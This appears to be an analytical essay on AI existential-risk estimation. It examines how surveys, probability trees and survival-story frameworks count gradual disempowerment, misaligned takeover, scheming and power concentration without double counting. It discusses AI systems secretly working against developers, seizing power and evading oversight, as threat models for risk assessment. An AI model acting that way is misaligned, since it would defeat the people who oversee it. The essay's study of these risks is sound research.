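Mowshowitz's way of organising the risks avoids some of this overlap. In what he calls Phase 1, humanity has to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, and if it fails it has lost. Phase 2 begins only if it succeeds. Humans then have to keep control of the future alongside AI systems that are better than they are at nearly everything. Gradual disempowerment is the default way of failing Phase 2, so by construction it happens only in worlds that have survived the faster dangers. The probabilities can be added:

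P(catastrophe) = P(fail Phase 1) + P(pass Phase 1) × P(fail Phase 2, given a pass)

Suppose the invented ledger's 35 points are all Phase 1 failures. Moving 5 points from "no catastrophe" then implies about an 8% chance that humanity fails Phase 2, since 5 is 7.7% of the remaining 65. Mowshowitz is far more pessimistic, calling disempowerment the baseline scenario for worlds that reach Phase 2. If that means at least an even chance, it adds at least 32.5 points, for a total of at least 67.5%. Davidson's 3 points correspond to a chance of less than 5%. On that reading, the two estimates for the same 65 points differ by a factor of more than ten, a disagreement that careful accounting cannot resolve.

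The ordering leaves out erosion that begins during Phase 1 and helps cause a failure there, which is why the co-author cared about erosion. Futures where this happens are Phase 1 failures, so they should stay in the first term.

Mowshowitz also distinguishes the point when humanity can no longer regain control from the point when people die. He quotes the AI researcher known as davidad, who expected an irrecoverable loss of control within 1 to 5 years but human extinction only after 10 to 20, partly because robotics is difficult. Both events belong to the same catastrophe, so someone who entered "loss of control by 2030" and "extinction by 2045" as separate risks would count it twice.

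*Sense-making about extreme power concentration* proposes sorting the scenarios less by speed than by whether somebody is deliberately seeking power or the outcome emerges from many separate decisions. A power grab could take years of democratic backsliding, while extremely persuasive AI could disempower most people quickly without anyone having planned it. This distinction fits the 2025 dispute better than speed does, since Davidson's main disagreement with the gradual disempowerment paper is about how far things can go wrong when nobody is seeking power. But it sorts scenarios by cause rather than outcome. Both misaligned AI takeover and gradual disempowerment could leave power highly concentrated, so a separate category for concentrated power would overlap with them unless it was limited to concentration among humans.

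### A commenter's 40% and 10%

One commenter who sided with the paper put the probability of something in the region of gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and loss of democracy at about 40%. They gave about 20% to scheming, in which AI systems secretly work against their developers, and about 10% to direct takeover once precautions had reduced the danger.

Given the 40% and 10% estimates, the chance of at least one outcome is between 40% and 50%, depending on how much they overlap. It is 40% if every direct takeover happens in a world that also fits the 40% description, 46% if the two are independent, and 50% if they never coincide. The commenter's reasoning suggests a figure in the lower part of this range. They argued that competition would tempt companies to sacrifice even basic safety features for performance, and that AI police might lose their funding if they got in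 the way of growth. Those pressures would make takeover more likely in the same worlds where people were already losing influence.

The 40% is also hard to compare with other people's estimates of gradual disempowerment, because it includes power concentration, which Kulveit and colleagues treat separately. In the invented ledger, it would cover both the power-concentration and gradual lines. It might also include some "no catastrophe" futures, since a country can lose its democracy and later recover it. The 40% to 50% range is therefore the chance of something very bad, and the chance of an existential catastrophe could be lower.

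Elsewhere, the same commenter added two probabilities with less risk of double counting. The person they were answering had given a 20% chance to scheming and a 10% chance to AI systems that lie egregiously "even absent scheming". The commenter combined these into a risk of roughly 30%. If the 10% is the chance of a future with lying but no scheming, the total is exactly 30%. If it is the chance of lying within the 80% of futures without scheming, the total is 28%. Under either reading the two cases don't overlap, because "even absent scheming" restricts the second to futures without scheming. The commenter's own 40% and 10% had no such restriction.

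## What survey questions about extinction and disempowerment include

The best-known surveys of AI researchers also ask for one number that covers several outcomes. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016, inviting people who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest round, from 2024. The questions have stayed almost the same between rounds, so the larger 2023 round, with 2,778 respondents, is a good enough guide to what they include. Its percentages are three years old and predate today's AI agents.

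The surveys ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the researchers wanted to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. A respondent who answers 10% might therefore be assigning all of it to extinction, all of it to disempowerment, or some to each.

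### Three versions of one question

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about human extinction or disempowerment. The cause was "future AI advances" in the broad version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the version about control. The third version was the broad one limited to the next 100 years. AI Impacts also gave all respondents a more general question, which asked them to assume that very advanced AI would exist and to divide 100% among five descriptions of its long-run impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

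Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

| Event | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

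Going by the medians, researchers considered a disaster from uncontrolled AI twice as likely as a disaster from AI in general. The last column shows a much smaller difference. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a few different answers can move the median from one to the other. Of the people who saw the broad version, 47% gave an answer of at least 10%. If slightly more than half had done so, its median would also have been 10%.

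A median can also stay the same when opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023 the median probability of an "extremely bad" impact stayed at 5%, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

### A part that seems likelier than the whole

If human inability to control AI causes extinction, then AI advances have caused extinction. The reverse doesn't hold, because people could also destroy themselves with AI that obeys them perfectly, for instance in a war. The control event is therefore a part of the broad event, and a part cannot be likelier than the whole:

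P(inability to control AI causes it) ≤ P(AI advances cause it)

Anyone who gave 5% to the broad event and 10% to the control event would be breaking this rule, but nobody answered both versions. Suppose three people see the broad version and answer 2%, 5% and 12%, while three others see the control version and answer 4%, 10% and 20%. The medians are 5% and 10%, yet all six people may be coherent. The second group may be more worried about AI, and might have given even higher answers to the broad version.

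That explanation works less well when hundreds of people are assigned at random, because the groups should hold similar views. If everyone in a population gives the part a probability no higher than the whole, the population's median for the part cannot be higher than its median for the whole. So either the reversal came from chance differences between the groups, or some people would have contradicted themselves if they had answered both versions.

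The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. If their views were identical, random assignment would still produce a gap of about four points in the last column roughly one time in ten. But the 2022 survey found the same medians, 5% and 10%, in much smaller groups. The wording probably affected some answers, but we can't tell whose from the data. A person who saw both versions side by side might have noticed the problem and corrected it.

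Respondents may also have read the control version differently than AI Impacts intended. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that people lose control of AI, and a 40% chance of disaster if they do, should answer 10%. A hurried reader could take the loss of control as given and answer 40%. Naming a mechanism may also have made the disaster easier to picture.

AI Impacts itself uses the rule about parts and wholes to combine the three versions of the question. If some people give at least 5% to the broad event, others to the event within a century, and others to a more specific version of it, then the whole group can be taken to give at least 5% to the broad event. This is a sound lower bound. But the same reasoning applied to the control version alone gives a median of at least 10% for the broad event, while people asked directly about the broad event gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts sensibly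 uses the lower figure as its headline.

The 100-year version doesn't have this problem. Its mean was 14.4%, against 16.2% for the broad version, so respondents seem to have placed nearly all of the risk within a century. A reader discussing the results in *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition* also thought it far-fetched that much of the risk lay beyond that. Either respondents expected any slow decline to finish by about 2123, or few of them had a very slow decline in mind.

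### Where slow loss of influence belongs

None of the versions specifies how fast the disaster happens. Whether gradual disempowerment counts depends on the words "similarly", "control" and "species":

| Future | Broad version | Control version | 100-year version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize power in 2060 and kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems seize power in 2060, and people live comfortably without influence | If that is "similarly" severe | If that is "similarly" severe | If that is "similarly" severe |
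| By 2080, people have permanently handed power to AI systems that each do what their owners ask | If severe enough | Unclear | If severe enough |
| The same handover becomes permanent in 2150 | If severe enough | Unclear | No |
| A small group uses obedient AI to rule forever | Unclear | Probably not | Unclear if it happens by 2123 |
| People lose much of their influence and later regain it | No | No | No |

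The third row is the central case in the 2025 gradual disempowerment paper, and it fits the control version awkwardly. Each owner can control their own AI system, but nobody can control what all the systems do together. One respondent might call that an inability to control AI, while another might call it a failure of politics or markets. The word "causing" is also odd for a gradual handover, because the permanent loss of control is itself the disaster. It makes more sense when AI systems seize power and then kill people, since the loss of control comes before the disaster.

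Power concentration is hard to classify for another reason. If twelve people rule the world through AI, nearly every human is powerless, but it isn't clear that the human species has been disempowered.

A reader who adopts the survey's 5% as their own estimate should therefore be careful about adding anything for gradual disempowerment. Under the broad version, the 5% already includes any slow decline that is permanent and severe enough, so adding another 3% for it would be double counting unless the reader has reason to think that respondents overlooked such declines. Some may well have overlooked them, because the survey came more than a year before the paper that made the idea widely known. In that case the reader should revise the 5% itself, because the category already included gradual declines.

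AI Impacts tested the questions by having people think aloud while they answered, but Grace acknowledges that it remains unclear how much of respondents' probability refers to literal extinction. Several respondents mentioned disasters other than extinction in their written comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those, which is some evidence that the share is low. Grace also says that the word "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does. Calling the result a risk of extinction could therefore mislead people about both what is likely to go wrong and how bad it would be.

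### Surveys that treat the pathways separately

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues listed some gradual and sudden scenarios separately, but it asked about concern rather than probability. In it, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. In one scenario, a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. In another, near-full automation of labour leaves most people economically powerless. In a third, AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce humans' role in making decisions.

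Respondents rated the catastrophe an extreme concern more often than the other two scenarios, although more than 30% considered each of the eleven scenarios worthy of substantial or extreme concern. These ratings can't be turned into shares of a total risk. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario may be concerning because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. The three scenarios can also happen together, and the one about decision-making could describe either a slow erosion or the aftermath of a coup.

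Another set of questions concerned the traits of AI systems in 2043. The median respondent considered only one of the eleven traits, taking actions to gain power, less likely than not, though several of the others would also make AI harder to trust. A person could hold that view and still give a 10% chance to a disaster from uncontrolled AI. They might think a few power-seeking systems would be enough to cause one, or expect control to fail without any system seeking power. Only the second belief would make the 10% mainly an estimate of gradual failure.

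More recent surveys have mostly kept the combined question. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the broad version, word for word, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers in 2023. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so some models may be repeating a published number without considering which futures it covers. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that they share a definition of disempowerment.

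*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that used an adapted version of the same question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The organisers had added a remark about AI development being "unimpeded" and had people choose from ranges instead of writing a number. They also surveyed an audience that had chosen to attend, at a time when AI was far more capable than in 2023. The outcome was still extinction or severe disempowerment, so differences in definition are only one reason estimates vary, and sometimes not the main one.

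### The same label for different events

People who quote these surveys often shorten the description of the outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, calls the mean answer to the 100-year version a "14.4% extinction risk", although respondents were also counting disempowerment.

This shortening makes some comparisons look more informative than they are. Grace and colleagues mention a 2022 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, in which participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, and 3% among AI experts. That 3% isn't directly comparable to the 5% from the 2023 survey, which also covers futures in which people survive without power. If those futures make up most of the 5%, the two groups of AI experts may disagree considerably about extinction, even though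 their figures are close.

Individual estimates vary even more in what they cover. The philosopher William MacAskill gives 2.6% to misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and about 8% to extinction or disempowerment through AI in other ways. Because the second estimate excludes the first event, the two can be added, for a total of a little under 11%. David Duvenaud's 70–80% by 2100, mentioned earlier, covers the destruction of much of what humanity values, from any cause.

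The factor of seven between Duvenaud's and MacAskill's estimates doesn't by itself show that one is more pessimistic, because they estimate different events and neither event contains the other. Only Duvenaud's includes cases where people remain in charge but a century of competition destroys most of what they care about, and it also covers disasters unrelated to AI. MacAskill's includes cases where people lose all power to AI systems that go on protecting what humanity values, which Duvenaud's may exclude.

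The two probably disagree about what will happen. Someone who accepted both sets of numbers would have to give at least 59% to futures that are terrible by Duvenaud's standard but in which AI neither kills nor disempowers humanity, and few people hold that view. Still, the gap between 70% and 11% doesn't measure their disagreement, because an unknown part of it exists only because the two estimates are for different events.

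Time limits and conditions cause similar problems. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two recent estimates of the risk of human extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without giving a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's estimate is higher, but if he thinks a slowdown is likely, his overall estimate could easily be lower than Irving's.

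### Whether permanent disempowerment is doom

Some writers on AI safety forums argue that a low "p(doom)" (probability of disaster from AI) can hide a bleak expectation. A person who says 5% may be counting only the futures in which everyone dies, and may think that otherwise AI systems will probably run the world permanently and treat people well. The forum writers consider this a catastrophe too, so they think the 5% makes the person seem to agree with people who expect humanity to stay in charge.

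Others reply that a comfortable but subordinate humanity isn't doomed. People could have long, healthy lives, friends and interesting things to do, and most people today already have very little influence over the direction of civilisation. On this view, calling such a future "doom" makes the word useless for warning about extinction.

The reply is strongest if the comfort is secure. People who have lost all power can't do anything if the AI systems in charge start treating them worse, and nobody can promise that this won't happen. A subordinate humanity might also achieve only a tiny part of what it could have, for example if AI systems settled other star systems and left people with one planet. Forecasts of what AI will do can't settle whether this is a drastic loss, because that depends on how much weight a person gives to what humanity might have become.

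Survey respondents differ on which futures count as disempowerment. In February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The group was self-selected, so these figures are weak evidence of expert opinion in general. In the comments, one person did not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are now no longer existed. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. A third counted only futures in which humanity lost control and almost none of its values survived. A future with kind AI rulers could therefore count toward one person's estimate but not another's.

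The AI Impacts results may reflect the same disagreement. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" impact was 9%, well below the mean of 16.2% for extinction or similar disempowerment. A reader of *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition* suggested that answers like these would be consistent if some people thought severe disempowerment was good, then realised that he had misread which questions the post was comparing. His idea fits this pair of questions fairly well, though people would only need to believe that disempowerment can be less than extremely bad. But people may also give a lower number to "extremely bad" because they have to divide 100% among five outcomes. Each respondent answered the "extremely bad" question and one of the other three, so an analysis of individual answers could show how common the difference is, but not why it occurs.

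The link between takeover and disempowerment also depends on definitions. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales uses "takeover" to mean AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment, so takeover entails disempowerment by definition. Bales then asks what would have to be true for AI systems' gain in power to cause humans to lose theirs. Power isn't a fixed quantity, so AI systems could gain it without humans losing any. For example, AI systems that built industries on the Moon might become enormously powerful while people on Earth could still do everything they can do now. For people to lose power, the systems would have to take over things that people depend on, or stop people from getting what they want.

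Under a looser definition, takeover means only that AI systems make the most important decisions. To convert a probability of takeover into a probability of disempowerment, a person then also needs to estimate how likely such a takeover is to permanently disempower humanity. If they give takeover a 20% chance and think 80% of takeovers would permanently disempower humanity, takeover contributes 16 percentage points to their estimate of disempowerment. They would then have to add the probability of disempowerment without a takeover.

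### One set of beliefs, several numbers

The effect of a definition is easiest to see when beliefs stay fixed. Suppose someone assigns the invented probabilities in the table below and gives the remaining 60% to futures in which none of these things happens. Each column lists the percentage points they would count under one definition of doom.

| Future | Extinction | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Destruction of much of what humanity values |
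|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| People survive without power, and much of what they value is gone | – | 12 | 12 |
| People survive without power, but comfortably and with their values respected | – | 10 | – |
| People keep power but destroy much of what they value | – | – | 14 |
| **Reported probability of doom** | **4%** | **26%** | **30%** |

This person can honestly report 4%, 26% or 30%, or 40% if they count every row. They expect the same things to happen in each case, but a critic who compared their 4% from one interview with their 26% from another might conclude that they had become much more worried.

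The extra 22 points come entirely from the person counting more futures as catastrophic. Their probability for each row hasn't changed, so they would still pay the same for a bet on any row.

Reading about gradual disempowerment can change both which outcomes a person counts and how likely they think those outcomes are. Suppose someone reported 4% because they counted only extinction. After reading the 2025 paper, they decide to count permanent disempowerment too, and they move 5 of the 60 points they had given to harmless futures to the second row. They now report 31%. Recalculating their old estimate under the new definition gives 26%, so 22 points of the rise come from the new definition and only 5 from a change in what they expect.

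## Probability trees built so that their branches do not overlap

People who agree on a definition of catastrophe can still count the same future twice. People build probability trees partly to prevent this. Each fork divides the remaining futures into groups that cannot overlap, so every future is at the end of exactly one branch.

### The map of the doom debate

Participants in the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, put an interactive tree of this kind online. They wanted a structure that people with very different views could share, as Herrington explains in *We made a map of the doom debate*, so they restricted it to mathematical statements. Users choose an event, such as existential catastrophe, and a deadline, such as 30 years. They then assign probabilities at four forks:

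- Does AI make the event more likely?
- If it does, does most of the danger come from one AI system or from several?
- If it comes from one, does that system have an internal model of the danger? A simple missile detector that a nuclear power trusts with retaliation would not.
- If it has a model, does it expect the catastrophe, or is it making a mistake?

The team added the last fork after noticing, while splitting up the possible worlds, that they had been assuming dangerous AI systems would want the danger to happen. They now consider mistakes by powerful and otherwise aligned systems significantly more likely than before.

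To find the probability of a kind of world, users multiply the probabilities along the path that leads to it. They multiply the result by the chance of catastrophe in such a world, and then add up the contributions from all the branches. With invented numbers:

| Kind of world | Probability of the world | Chance of catastrophe there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not raise the risk | 0.20 | 5% | 1.0% |
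| Several AI systems | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 20% | 9.6% |
| One system, no internal model | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.08 | 10% | 0.8% |
| One system that expects the catastrophe | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 60% | 7.2% |
| One system that makes a mistake | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 20% | 2.4% |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **21.0%** |

The website displays two numbers at most nodes, and only the main one can be added directly to the total. For "one system", the main number would be 10.4%, the probability that the world has one dominant system and the catastrophe happens. The second number would be 13%, the probability of the same outcome given that AI raises the risk. It has to be multiplied by 0.8, the probability that AI raises the risk, before it is added.

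The contributions from worlds where AI raises the risk add up to 20%. That total includes every catastrophe in those worlds, even pandemics unrelated to AI, so it isn't quite the risk from AI.

### Exclusive branches cannot be independent

The team describes the branches as both independent and mutually exclusive. Mutually exclusive events have P(A and B) = 0 and independent events have P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), so two branches can be both only if at least one has a probability of zero.

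In the example, worlds with several AI systems have a probability of 0.48 and worlds with one dominant system have a probability of 0.32. If these were independent, about 15% of futures would be of both kinds, but none are, because the branches do not overlap. Learning that one system dominates would lower the probability of the other branch from 0.48 to zero, so the two are strongly dependent. The team describes this dependence when it explains that raising the probability of one branch lowers the others at the same level.

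"Independent" here probably means "separate", and the site's arithmetic requires only that the branches not overlap. A reader who took the word in its statistical sense would combine the five contributions with the formula for independent events and get 19.6% instead of 21%, because that formula subtracts overlaps that don't exist here.

Independence matters more for another feature of the site, which lets users enter a range for each probability. In one mode, the program draws a value from each range independently to show how much the total varies. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world, and the chance of catastrophe in each is either 10% or 30%, depending on how hard alignment is. Independent draws produce a total of 20% half the time. But if alignment is equally hard in both kinds of world, the total is always 10% or 30%. The independent mode then understates the user's uncertainty,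 even though the branches do not overlap.

### Placing erosion that ends in takeover

None of the forks separates gradual from sudden failure. Suppose thousands of AI systems replace people in firms and ministries over twenty years, and then one system seizes control. AI clearly raises the risk in this world, but the world is harder to place at the next fork. The team assigns a world to the single-system branch if one system affects the risk more than all the others combined.

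That rule can give two answers, depending on which development a person considers first. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is zero without either development, 5% with erosion alone, 10% with the power-seeking system in an otherwise healthy society, and 30% with both. Each is then needed for most of the danger when both are present. Someone who starts with the erosion attributes 5 points to it and the other 25 to the system, and so puts the world in the single-system branch. Someone who starts with the system attributes 10 points to it and 20 to the erosion, and so puts the world in the branch for several systems.

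The total stays the same as long as the user picks one branch and sticks to it, but the choice can distort comparisons between users. The site can identify the disagreements that matter most between two people. In Herrington's example, persuading user A that catastrophe has a 15% chance in multi-system worlds, not 10%, would raise A's total by 2.2 points, which implies that A gives such worlds a probability of 0.44. If two users agree about everything but place erosion followed by takeover in different branches, the site will report a false disagreement.

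Quiet disempowerment without a takeover fits the branch for several systems more easily, but that branch also contains conflicts between AI systems and human panic over a rival country's AI. The branch's 9.6% in the example is therefore not an estimate of the probability of gradual disempowerment. Users would also have to decide whether thousands of copies of one company's model, each running a different office, count as one system or thousands.

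A commenter on Herrington's post wanted a question about whether take-off would be slow or fast. The reply was that users can change the deadline. That helps with the timing of a catastrophe, but it doesn't distinguish a slow decline from a sudden coup, since both could be complete in year 25.

### Dividing survival instead of doom

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the other end and divide up the futures in which AI does not destroy humanity over the next few thousand years. They describe four survival stories:

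- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Doom requires all four to fail, so its probability is a product:

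P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(ban fails, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

Conditional probabilities keep the branches from overlapping. Cappelen and colleagues use the analogy of a castaway whom either of two companies might rescue. If both send a boat, either company could get the credit. But estimating the chance of rescue requires only the probability that the first company sends a boat and the probability that the second sends one if the first doesn't.

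They illustrate the method with five imaginary estimators. The middle columns give the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed:

| Estimator | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
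| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers because every story faces serious difficulties. They argue that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% would still need to give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance in the remaining futures to keep doom at or below 5%. They also report a range of roughly 24% to 81% for a person who gives each story between 5% and 25%, but the lower end should be about 32% (0.75⁴).

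The product also implies a partition. The alignment fan gives 10% to a technical plateau, 18% to a ban, 36% to alignment, 14.4% to oversight and 21.6% to doom, which add up to 100%.

These results depend on people giving conditional answers, and it is easy to give unconditional ones by mistake. Cappelen and colleagues note that conflict between AI systems and humanity would make both alignment and oversight harder. Suppose someone gives alignment a 50% chance of success, and oversight a 50% chance in general but only 20% if alignment has failed. Their probability of doom, given that extremely powerful AI exists, should be 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. Using the general figure for oversight would give 25%. Grossi (2025) makes a related criticism in *What are the odds?*, arguing that for a person with no reason to favour one possibility over another, the structural relationships between the layers make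 doom more likely than it first seems.

If erosion followed by takeover destroys humanity, all four stories have failed, and the tree counts that future once, as doom. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately don't ask whether the destruction comes through weapons, an engineered virus or gradual economic disempowerment, so they need no rule for mixed cases. However, this also means their method can't show how much of the risk is gradual.

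The tree can show how erosion raises the total probability of doom. Cappelen and colleagues observe that as people build AI into their private lives, culture and economies, further development becomes harder to resist. The most plausible routes to a ban include accidents that people can clearly blame on AI, and a slow loss of influence may never cause one. If the moderate optimist concluded from this that a ban had a 30% chance instead of 50%, and that dependence on AI also reduced the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 40%, the probability of doom would rise from 6.25% to 10.5%. The estimate then includes erosion as a risk factor, without a separate line for it that could be double counted.

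### Harmless goals and powerless humans

Whether disempowered humans have "survived" depends on what they have lost. Cappelen and colleagues count three outcomes as a failure to survive: extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. They do not include loss of control, in which AI systems rule politically but people keep considerable freedom in their personal lives.

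Cappelen and colleagues count AI systems as aligned if they lack the goal of destroying humanity, even if they don't serve people or share their values. One version of the alignment story is "subjugation", in which AI systems seize the Earth and leave humanity in something like a wildlife refuge. In happier versions, AI systems take over world government but otherwise let people flourish. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that subjugation won't fully count as survival on some definitions. In a later reply to critics, they describe the alignment story as one in which people succeed in aligning AI with human values, a more demanding standard.

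Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, treat the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe however it comes about. A reader who agrees with them can't use a P(doom) from *AI Survival Stories* without adjusting it, because some of the outcomes they consider catastrophic fall in that paper's alignment cell.

Suppose a quarter of the alignment fan's 36% consists of worlds where AI systems rule permanently and people live comfortably. Counting those 9 points as catastrophe raises the total from 21.6% to 30.6%. Cappelen and colleagues invite readers to substitute their own definition of doom, but doing so here changes more than one layer. Under the stricter definition, alignment succeeds in 37.5% of the cases that reach it, down from 50%. Changing only that number gives a total of 27%, because the calculation still assumes that oversight prevents catastrophe in 40% of the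 benignly ruled worlds. It prevents catastrophe in none of them, since AI systems rule those worlds permanently. Reaching 30.6% therefore also requires lowering the chance that oversight succeeds, given that everything else has failed, from 40% to 32%.

### Scenarios that a cell contains but nobody considered

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, a published reply, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the four stories are likely to leave something out. His example is a "multipolar" future with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, that nobody oversees in any normal sense. Humanity survives because the other systems would stop any one that tried to take control, much as no single human has yet been able to cause an existential catastrophe.

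Cappelen and colleagues treat such futures as a limiting case of oversight. Adding a fifth story, "any other way of surviving", would also guarantee a complete partition. Dung thinks neither solves the problem, because an estimate reflects the scenarios a person had in mind when making it, even if the label logically covers more. If the alignment fan pictured only interpretability tools and shutdown switches when giving oversight 40%, and would have said 50% after considering a balance of power among AI systems, P(doom) should be 18%, not 21.6%. The catch-all has the same weakness, since people tend to give too little weight to unnamed possibilities.

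Cappelen and colleagues published responses to all their critics in December 2025, but *AI Survival Stories* already contained an argument against relying on a balance of power. New capabilities will keep appearing, and for a while after each one, safety measures may lag behind the danger. A balance among AI systems would have to survive every such period for thousands of years. Dung would answer that with enough uncoordinated systems, no single one may ever become able to destroy humanity. The dispute is then about how stable the balance would be, and choosing different cells can't settle it.

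In Dung's example, where misaligned systems beyond human control hold one another in check, people may be alive but have little say in anything. Assigning more probability to this future could therefore lower P(doom) for Dung but raise it for someone who counts permanent disempowerment as doom.

The same reasoning applies to failures that nobody considered. When asked whether science will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, a person will probably imagine superintelligence. But Cappelen and colleagues define "extremely powerful" as capable of threatening humanity's survival, and they note that millions of roughly human-level systems might be enough. If such systems could also cause a permanent loss of autonomy by replacing people throughout the economy and government, then AI that stopped improving at that level would not count as a technical plateau. A person who overlooked this would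 overestimate the chance of a plateau and therefore underestimate the chance of doom.

Dung regards Cappelen and colleagues' method as giving an upper bound on the risk, because survival stories are easy to miss. The more traditional method of listing ways to be destroyed gives a lower bound, because those are easy to miss too. Both bounds allow only for omitted scenarios, and a person could still misjudge the ones they considered. The lower bound also fails if the destruction stories overlap, so Dung would make the probability of each one conditional on the earlier ones not happening. For example, someone who gives takeover a 20% chance, and gradual catastrophe a 5% chance if there is no takeover, gets a total risk of 20% + (0.80 × 5%) = 24%.

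Dung suggests using both methods on the same question and looking for conflicts. If the person with the 24% lower bound also accepted the alignment fan's numbers, that bound would exceed their upper bound of 21.6%. One of the estimates might be wrong, or they might have counted comfortable disempowerment as doom in one calculation and as survival in the other.

### The 23% estimate for power concentration

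A tree can also isolate one part of the risk by assuming certain conditions at the top. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. It combines gut estimates with a simple model, and the ranges are wide.

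Most of the futures nonplus has in mind involve heads of government. Two routes contribute most to the 23%. In one, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government allies with a leading AI company. nonplus puts routes involving a company leader at about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see the threat and has the means to stop it.

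The 23% doesn't overlap with misaligned takeover because it is conditional on alignment being solved. AI systems that reliably do what their controllers intend don't seize power from them, so the condition excludes every misaligned takeover. This holds only if the condition covers all the systems that matter, for as long as they matter. The two can overlap if "solved" means only that somebody has found a method, whether or not companies use it.

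Before the 23% can join a total, it has to be multiplied by the probability of its conditions:

P(superintelligence) × P(alignment solved, given superintelligence) × 23%

Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance of being developed, and alignment has a 60% chance of succeeding if it is. A 23% risk that applies only when both happen contributes 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.23, or about 11%. If half of the alignment failures end in takeover, misaligned takeover contributes 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 16%. These branches do not overlap, so the two contributions can be added to give 27%. Adding the raw 23% to the 16% would give 39%, which is too high because the 23% applies to only 48% of futures.

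The 11% may underestimate the chance of power concentration, because a small group might also take control with AI that falls short of superintelligence or isn't fully aligned. It may also overestimate the chance of existential catastrophe, since a few rulers might govern well or eventually give up power. If 70% of such futures were existential catastrophes, the contribution would fall from 11% to about 8%.

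Erosion can still happen if alignment is solved. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, the researcher Rose Hadshar describes how power could concentrate in stages. People would lose economic importance, which would weaken their ability to resist, while damage to public knowledge and debate would prevent them from noticing. A power grab would then be easier. A reader who has a line for power concentration should count that whole sequence there.

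They could still add gradual disempowerment for futures in which alignment succeeds but no group of fewer than 25 people ends up in control. A 5% chance in those futures would add 0.48 × 0.77 × 5%, or a little under 2 percentage points. Tom Davidson, who thinks disempowerment mostly reduces to other risks, would presumably add less. Some of the added probability might also cover oligarchies of several hundred people, which many readers would call power concentration even though they are too large for nonplus's cut-off.

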